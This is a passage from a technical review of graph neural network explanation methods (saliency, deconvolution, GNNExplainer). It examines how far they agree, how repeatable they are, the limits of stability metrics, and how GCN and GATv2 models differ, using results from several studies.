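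With the penalties, an edge's gradient must exceed a threshold, not just be positive, for its mask value to rise. He, Rafiey and colleagues show that the size penalty adds the same constant to the slope of the loss for every edge, so a mask value rises only if the class term pushes it up by more than that constant. The entropy penalty has no slope at a mask value of 0.5, but after the first step it speeds up the mask value's movement in the direction it has started. The class term's push equals the edge's gradient times one minus the predicted probability. If the model gives its predicted class a probability of 99 per cent, an edge therefore needs a gradient above 0.5 to overcome a size penalty of 0.005. GNNExplainer can discard weakly helpful edges because the model is confident.

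The link also breaks when edges depend on one another. Suppose a neighbour's own message lowers the output by 3, but the neighbour also passes on a message from a document two steps away that raises the output by 5. In the full graph, the gradient of the neighbour's edge is 2, and deleting the edge would lower the output by 2. GNNExplainer starts with all mask values at 0.5, which halves the passed-on message before it reaches the neighbour. The edge's gradient is then −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, so the optimisation begins by lowering the mask value of an edge that supports the prediction. He, Rafiey and colleagues acknowledge that considering edges one at a time can miss such dependencies.

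In the red-and-blue experiment, GNNExplainer's mask almost matched a simple mask that keeps only the edges with positive gradients, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. A three-colour version gave the same similarity. The two-colour version used a learning rate of 0.5, fifty times PyTorch Geometric's default, to make sure that GNNExplainer converged.

The similarities of 0.85 on the infection task and 0.96 for one Cora node are harder to interpret, because any two non-negative masks have a high cosine similarity if both include most edges. If 90 per cent of the edges have positive gradients, a mask that gives every edge the same value has a similarity of 0.95 to the simple mask. If all the edges do, random scores between 0 and 1 reach about 0.87. The comparisons with a full mask and with random scores, which He, Rafiey and colleagues also plot for GCN, GATv2 and a third architecture, therefore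 matter more than the raw figures. A high similarity would still not show that GNNExplainer and the gradients pick the same top edges, because the simple mask gives all the edges it keeps the same value.

Daza, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*, found much less agreement between the two kinds of method. They trained two-layer GCNs without labels and explained the similarity the model computes between two nodes. They split the edges at a mask value of 0.5 for GNNExplainer and at zero for gradients, then recomputed the similarity from each part alone. Their measure, effect overlap, is 0 if one part always raises the similarity and the other always lowers it, and 1 if both parts always have the same effect. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, it was 0.40 to 0.57 for GNNExplainer and 0.02 to 0.25 for the plain gradient.

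For example, if the edges above the threshold raise the similarity for 90 of 100 pairs and those below it for 60, the effect overlap is 0.54. GNNExplainer's mask was a poor guide to whether an edge raised or lowered the similarity. One weakness of the comparison is that Daza and colleagues multiplied each edge by its score instead of keeping it at full strength, so some edges in the gradient test had negative weights. A similarity score is also a different target from a class probability. The result does not contradict the theory, which concerns classifiers, but it suggests that the theory may not extend to other tasks.

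### Measured agreement on real data

The closest direct comparison on a large real network comes from cancer research. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a three-layer network to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue. The nodes were proteins, the edges were known interactions between them, and the features were gene activity in 1,222 tissue samples. They applied saliency, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to the same trained model. LRP passes the output back through the network, keeping the total the same at each layer.

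For each protein, they divided the average importance of the nodes one and two steps away by that of more distant nodes, and ranked about 11,000 proteins by the result. These are the ranks of four well-known cancer genes:

| Gene | Integrated gradients | Saliency | LRP | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 79 | 1,176 | 1,253 | 8,611 |
| BRCA1 | 900 | 3,007 | 5,479 | 8,948 |
| ESR1 | 20 | 2,899 | 1,136 | 6,714 |
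| MYC | 27 | 4,263 | 3,291 | 7,718 |

Saliency gave the direct neighbourhoods of these genes 2.0 to 2.8 times as much importance as the rest of the network, while GNNExplainer gave them 0.13 to 0.27 times as much. But the two methods had performed similarly on small artificial graphs with a known answer. When the signal ran along a chain of five nodes, saliency placed 50 per cent of its importance on those nodes and GNNExplainer 48 per cent.

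Part of the disagreement comes from how the methods treat well-connected proteins. When Higgins and colleagues corrected the scores for each protein's number of links, GNNExplainer's rank for TP53 improved from 8,611 to 1,865, while saliency's barely changed, from 1,176 to 1,167. Much of the difference for this gene therefore comes from GNNExplainer's bias against proteins with many links.

The study also counted how many of each method's 50 highest-scoring genes belonged to a known gene's neighbourhood, but not how many genes two methods shared. These counts give only an upper limit on the overlap. Integrated gradients had 24 genes from MYC's neighbourhood in its top 50 and GNNExplainer had 9, so the two lists can share at most 35 genes. For saliency and GNNExplainer, the tightest limit is 45 of 50, which is too high to show much about their agreement. The study did not test deconvolution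 or a GAT.

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, did include deconvolution. They trained models on 50,000 molecules to recognise patterns such as a particular atom or ring, so they knew which atoms should matter. The results below are for a graph isomorphism network, in which each node adds up its neighbours' messages. The middle column gives the probability that an atom in the pattern scores higher than one outside it. The last column gives the share of molecules without the pattern in which no atom's score stands out, which is the correct result.

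| Explainer | Finds the pattern | No false highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Saliency and deconvolution look alike in the middle column but very different in the last one, so their scores must differ. Proszewska and colleagues also report that even methods built on similar principles can give markedly different explanations of the same molecule. Deconvolution's atom and bond scores also conflict, with the atom scores avoiding false highlights in 79 per cent of cases and the bond scores in only 38 per cent.

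GNNExplainer's explanations depend on its random start, which limits how closely any other method can agree with it. In *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), explanations of size 10 from separate runs on the same model had a Jaccard index of about 0.5, so they shared roughly 6.7 of their 10 elements. One minus the Jaccard index is a distance, so a fixed list cannot be close to several lists that are far from one another. With runs this different, the average Jaccard index between GNNExplainer and a method that always returns the same top 10 can be at most about 0.75.

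### What nobody has measured for deconvolution

None of these studies reports a rank correlation or top-k overlap between deconvolution and either saliency or GNNExplainer for a GCN or GATv2 model. The four measures of Llorente and colleagues and the faithfulness measure of Nerini and colleagues each compare a ranking with the model's predictions.

The benchmark contains one indirect sign of agreement. In both regression tasks, deconvolution and guided backpropagation have identical faithfulness scores and need the same number of changes to alter the prediction, for both features and edges. The standard deviations also match. Given these results, the two methods almost certainly ranked the inputs the same way. They give the same scores whenever no inactive unit receives a positive signal. In the classification tasks, their feature results differ slightly.

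For a two-layer GCN, the missing comparison only has to test whether saliency, like deconvolution, ranks neighbours by path weight alone. Testing this on every Cora node would take less than an hour of computing, including one run of GNNExplainer. GATv2 needs a separate measurement because path weight does not determine deconvolution's ranking in that model.

### Is disagreement a fault?

Higgins and colleagues attribute the differences they found to the methods' different objectives. Saliency measures local sensitivity, while GNNExplainer looks for a sufficient explanation, which can leave out nodes that contribute. On this view, the methods can disagree without either being wrong. The three-node network supports this, because b does have the larger gradient and a does support class one.

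Different objectives do not explain every disagreement. Two GNNExplainer runs have the same objective, so their differences are noise. On a two-layer GCN, deconvolution's ranking does not depend on the trained weights, so where it differs from saliency, the difference is not evidence about the model. Each method can be tested against its own objective. For saliency, this means changing each neighbour's features slightly and checking whether the output moves as much as the scores predict. For GNNExplainer, it means keeping only the top-ranked edges and checking whether the predicted class stays the same.

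A common response to disagreement is to combine the methods. Higgins and colleagues converted the scores to percentiles and averaged them, and a search for the best weights gave 0.69 to integrated gradients, 0.31 to saliency and zero to LRP and GNNExplainer. TP53 rose to rank 5 and BRCA1 to 72, but ESR1 fell from 20 to 70 and MYC from 27 to 54. They judged the gain on the same four genes that had motivated the score's design, so it may be smaller for other genes. Averaging can also lose correct rankings. In the three-node network, averaging the ranks from saliency and gradient×input ties a and b, although they differ in both sensitivity and support.

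*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* makes agreement between explainers a goal of training the model. That could make explanations easier to use, but agreement does not guarantee that they are right. For example, saliency, deconvolution and GNNExplainer missed neighbours to almost exactly the same extent in Llorente and colleagues' GCNs without self-loops.

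## Repeatability, and differences between GCN and GAT

Two explanations of the same node can differ because the user reran the explainer, retrained the model, chose another architecture or altered the graph. Only rerunning the explainer on the same trained model and graph shows how much the explainer itself varies. In the other cases, the model's calculation may have changed, and a faithful explanation should then change too.

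| What changes | What a different explanation can mean |
|---|---|
| nothing but the run | the explainer has a random step |
| the model, retrained with a new random seed | the explainer has a random step, or the new model uses other inputs |
| the architecture | either of these, or the explainer suits one architecture better |
| a few edges of the graph | the model reaches its prediction differently, or the explainer overreacts |

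### Repeat runs on one model

Saliency and deconvolution have no random step, so a second run returns the same scores. GNNExplainer starts from a random mask. To measure the effect, Nerini and colleagues generate pairs of explanations for the same target. For edges, they keep only the scores in the computation graph and divide each list of scores by its length (the square root of the sum of squares), which gives $\hat s_1$ and $\hat s_2$. The stability of the pair is

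$$1 - \frac{\|\hat s_1 - \hat s_2\|_2}{2}$$

For features, they compute this distance once for the target's own features and once for those of all other nodes, and average the two.

Saliency and deconvolution score 1.00 for repeatability in every task. GNNExplainer scores 0.97 for features and 0.96 for edges in node classification, and between 0.96 and 0.99 in the other tasks. These figures are averages over GCN and GAT, so they do not show whether GNNExplainer is more repeatable on one of them.

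A repeatability score of 1.00 does not show that an explanation is faithful. Deconvolution gives the same ranking of neighbours in a two-layer GCN every time, but it ranks them by path weight alone. A score of 1.00 also requires a model without random steps. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a user who leaves it on afterwards gets different saliency scores from each run.

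### What the stability score misses

The stability measure barely reacts to a change in ranking, so even a score of 0.96 or 0.97 does not guarantee that the ranking stayed the same. Suppose one GNNExplainer run on the three-node network gives the neighbours a and b mask values of 0.28 and 0.26, and the next run gives them 0.26 and 0.28. The ranking has reversed, but the stability is still 0.96.

The reason is that mask values are never negative, so any two masks point in roughly the same direction. Nerini and colleagues describe 0 as the score of completely random explanations, but two masks cannot score below 0.29. Unrelated masks usually score much higher, as a calculation for long lists of independent values shows:

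| Two masks | Stability |
|---|---|
| identical | 1.00 |
| random starting values of a feature mask in PyTorch Geometric, before any optimisation | 0.96 |
| unrelated values spread evenly between 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.82 |
| unrelated values spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.65 |
| no element in common | 0.29 |

GNNExplainer's stability score of 0.97 for features is therefore about what two masks would score before any optimisation. Its masks do contain some signal, since they did well on feature pertinence in the same tests, but the stability score doesn't measure how much of the ranking repeats. Top-k overlap is more informative. In the GNNX-BENCH experiments, separate runs of GNNExplainer shared only about two thirds of their top elements.

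Nerini and colleagues recommend thresholds that have the same problem. They consider a stability of at least 0.95 suitable for regulatory reporting, which GNNExplainer reaches. In the same guidelines they warn that its 0.96 to 0.97 may be a problem for regulatory compliance, and this warning is a better guide than the threshold. For high-stakes uses they suggest a minimum of 0.80, which two unrelated masks with values between 0.27 and 0.73 would pass.

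### Shifted scores under partitioning

The 2026 paper by Llorente and colleagues contains a second, unintended test of repeatability. Their partitioning method explains several targets in one run, and they conclude that it yields "exactly the same explanations" as explaining one node at a time. Their appendix confirms this for saliency and deconvolution but not for GNNExplainer. These are GNNExplainer's results with 16 clusters and every cut edge restored, after rescaling each explanation to run from 0 to 1:

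| Graph and model | Explanations with a node that moved by more than 0.2 | Explanations with a node that moved by more than 0.5 | Nodes that moved by more than 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 83% | 49% | 12% |
| Cora, GATv2 | 74% | 31% | 7% |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 73% | 41% | 19% |
| CiteSeer, GATv2 | 67% | 27% | 14% |

Almost no node's score changed by more than 0.7, probably because mask values cannot change much in 100 steps. Nodes outside the computation graph score 0. If the other mask values lie between 0.27 and 0.73, their rescaled scores lie between 0.37 and 1 and cannot differ by more than 0.63. A change of more than 0.5 would then cover most of the possible range, and on Cora with a GCN, at least one node changed by that much in half of the explanations.

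Llorente and colleagues do not discuss why GNNExplainer's scores shift. The most likely cause is its random starting mask. Partitioning itself is unlikely to be the cause, because saliency's gradients pass through the same enlarged graph and its scores did not shift. The number of clusters also hardly matters. On Cora with a GCN, going from 16 to 128 clusters nearly quadruples the number of copied edges but raises the share of explanations with a shift above 0.2 only from 83 to 86 per cent. Fixing the random seed would not have helped, because the enlarged graph needs a longer mask and each node would still draw a different starting value.

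Joint optimisation may add to the shifts. A joint run learns one mask for all its targets, and PyTorch Geometric averages the size penalty over all the nodes that the model uses. If one target has 5 nodes in its computation graph and another has 100, explaining them separately gives each mask value a penalty weight of 1/5 for the small target and 1/100 for the large one. In a joint run the weight is 1/105 for both, and each target's class term is halved if the loss averages over targets. Relative to the class term, the penalty is then about ten times weaker for the small target and about twice as strong for the large one, so the best mask for each can change.

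Both causes are inferences, because the paper does not compare the explanations from two ordinary runs of GNNExplainer. That comparison might have needed no extra runs, since the researchers already ran every experiment three times to average the timings.

Stability can be above 0.9 despite these shifts because it is averaged over the whole mask, while a large change in a single node is enough for an explanation to count as shifted. For example, in a mask over 40 nodes, 38 could stay at 0.3, one could stay at 0.7 and one could rise from 0.3 to 0.7. The rescaled score of the last node goes from 0.43 to 1, so the explanation counts among those with a shift above 0.5, but its stability is still 0.91.

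On both graphs, the masks shifted more often for the GCN than for GATv2. A plausible reason is that the GCN relies less on the neighbours, since on both graphs it predicts the same class for more nodes after all their neighbours are removed. When the neighbours hardly affect the class, the class term does little to guide the mask, so the result depends more on the random start.

### Retrained models

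A new training seed gives a new model, which complicates the results of Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov. They trained GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to four layers to recognise types of random graph in two tasks. The first was to separate graphs with randomly placed links from graphs grown by attaching new nodes to well-connected ones, all with 300 nodes. The second was to sort randomised copies of four real networks, including US airports and human protein interactions, by how much of the original structure the copies preserved. Every model reached 100 per cent accuracy.

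Each node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (how many of its neighbours are linked to each other) and its core number (how deep it lies in a densely linked part of the graph). In the first task the two types of graph differ mainly in their degrees, so in theory degree should matter most. GNNExplainer usually rated the neighbours' average degree and the core number at least as important as degree. Only the clustering coefficient scored as expected, staying low throughout.

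The scores also changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the hidden states and the random seed. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov accept some variation with depth and hidden size, but they see the variation with the seed, which was extreme in some cases, as a sign that GNNExplainer is unstable.

The experiment cannot establish this because a new seed could have changed the model, the explainer or both, as the paper acknowledges. Degree, core number and neighbours' degree overlap heavily, so a network can reach perfect accuracy by relying on any of them. Networks that rely on different features have different correct explanations, so a low score for degree does not prove that the explainer is wrong.

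The three-node network shows how this can happen without any randomness in the explainer. Suppose retraining changes the second-layer weights from 2 and −3 to 3 and −1. The output rises from 5 to 11, so the class stays the same. The saliency scores of a and b change from 4 and 5 to 6 and 4. This reverses their order, though both sets of scores are correct.

Running GNNExplainer several times on each trained model would separate variation in the explainer from variation between models, since the spread within one model comes only from the explainer. Saliency could serve as another check because it is deterministic. If its scores also changed with the seed, the models themselves would differ. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov chose GNNExplainer because they believed other explainers score only subgraphs, but saliency, deconvolution and gradient×input all score features.

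### GCN, GAT and other architectures

Longa and colleagues asked which architectures are easiest to explain. They trained eight architectures on six synthetic datasets and applied ten explainers. These included saliency, guided backpropagation and GNNExplainer, but not deconvolution. They ranked the pairs of model and explainer by plausibility, which is agreement with the explanation built into each dataset, and by fidelity to the model's predictions.

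Their study contains little evidence about GAT, because the GCN reached the required training accuracy of 95 per cent on all six datasets but GAT reached it on only two. In those two, node features help determine the class, while in the other four the class depends on patterns of links. An attention layer gives each node a weighted average of its neighbours' features, so if all nodes start with the same features, they stay the same and the model cannot detect the pattern. This probably explains much of GAT's failure, although a GraphSAGE model, which also averages neighbours' features, reached full accuracy on one of the four.

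In graph classification, GCN was the easiest architecture to explain on average by both measures, and GIN was the hardest. The node-classification results are less consistent. Shapes is the BA-Shapes graph with planted houses, and in Infection, a node's class depends on its distance to an infected node. The Cheb architecture extends GCN's averaging to several steps per layer.

| Dataset and measure | Best single explanation | Easiest on average | Hardest on average |
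|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, plausibility | GraphSAGE | GCN | Cheb |
| Infection, plausibility | GCN | GraphSAGE | Cheb |
| Shapes, fidelity | GCN | GCN and GIN | GraphSAGE |
| Infection, fidelity | GIN | GIN | GCN |

Measured by fidelity, the GCN is among the easiest architectures to explain on one graph and the hardest on the other. GIN, the hardest to explain in graph classification, is among the easiest here. An architecture's explainability therefore does not carry over from one task to another.

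The explainers' ranking also depends on the task. In graph classification, edge saliency had the best plausibility and integrated gradients on edges had the best fidelity. In node classification, GNNExplainer did best on both plausibility and fidelity, averaged across architectures. Part of its lead in fidelity comes from the test, which for nodes measures only sufficiency, the property GNNExplainer optimises for.

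Ranks also don't show how large the differences are, and Longa and colleagues kept only the best-explained class for each combination, so their results describe the best case. On the coloured graphs, they found no explainer that worked well for GAT. They attributed this to attention, which operates on node features, and wrote that none of the explainers do. But saliency does, because it takes the gradient with respect to those features.

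The citation graphs are better evidence for comparing the two architectures, because GCN and GATv2 can both learn them. Among models with self-loops, GNNExplainer did best on loyalty for both architectures.

### Small changes to the graph

Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, found that small changes to a graph can greatly change explanations, including GNNExplainer's, without changing the prediction. They also describe earlier work on random changes, including an experiment in which six explainers proved fragile on graphs that kept their predicted class after 20 per cent of the edges were randomly flipped (existing edges removed or missing ones added).

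An unchanged class does not guarantee an unchanged calculation, however. Adding a link between a and b in the three-node network gives:

| | Output | Saliency of a, b and t | Deconvolution scores of a, b and t | Loss from removing a | Loss from removing b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 5 | 4, 5, 7 | 4, 4, 6 | 11 | −7 |
| With a link between a and b | 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 12 | −6 |

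The predicted class stays the same, but every node now has three paths to the output, so both methods give all three nodes equal scores. These scores correctly measure the effect of a small change in a feature, which is what saliency is designed for. But the effects of removing a and b have barely changed, so a user who wants to know which neighbour supports the prediction would see the explanation change for no good reason.

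The partitioning experiments show how differently GCN and GATv2 respond to missing edges. When Llorente and colleagues restored none of the edges cut by splitting a graph into 16 clusters, saliency changed as follows:

| Graph | Edges lost | GCN: explanations with a shift above 0.2 | GCN: above 0.7 | GATv2: above 0.2 | GATv2: above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 14% | 31% | 1.5% | 37% | 25% |
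| CiteSeer | 7% | 12% | 0.8% | 15% | 10% |
| PubMed | 17% | 24% | 0.4% | 42% | 16% |

Deconvolution's figures are within about one percentage point of these. Both architectures lost the same edges, but large shifts were 12 to 40 times as common with GATv2, possibly because it can put most of its attention on a single neighbour, whose score then drops from near 1 to 0 when its edge disappears. A GCN's fixed degree factors spread the weight more evenly.

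Some of these shifts are justified, because a neighbour that the model can no longer reach should score zero. The paper does not report how many predictions changed, so the table measures how much saliency depends on a few edges but cannot show whether the explanations became less faithful. This dependence is still a reason to recompute the explanation after deleting a few edges at random when using GATv2 models on graphs with missing or wrong links.

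### Seeds, averages and spread

An auditor may need reproducible output, which a fixed seed gives. The explainer's seed should be separate from the training seed, and the trained weights should be saved, so that a repeat run does not also change the model. Starting every mask value at exactly 0.5 would also remove the randomness, but the order in which the optimiser moves the values would still determine which of several equally good masks it finds.

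Averaging several runs reduces the noise. If the mask values of a and b scatter around 0.28 and 0.26, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, about one run in four would rank b first. Averages of 15 runs would rank b first only about three times in a thousand.

Averages can mislead when runs settle on different explanations. If half the runs keep only the target t and half keep only a, the average gives both a moderate score, although no run kept both. Reporting how often each node appears among the top few avoids this.

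Each score should come with its spread across runs, and two neighbours should count as tied if their scores differ by less than the uncertainty of their averages. Claims about the data, rather than about one trained network, require several retrained models even if the method is deterministic, and the report should give the spread between models separately from the spread between runs.
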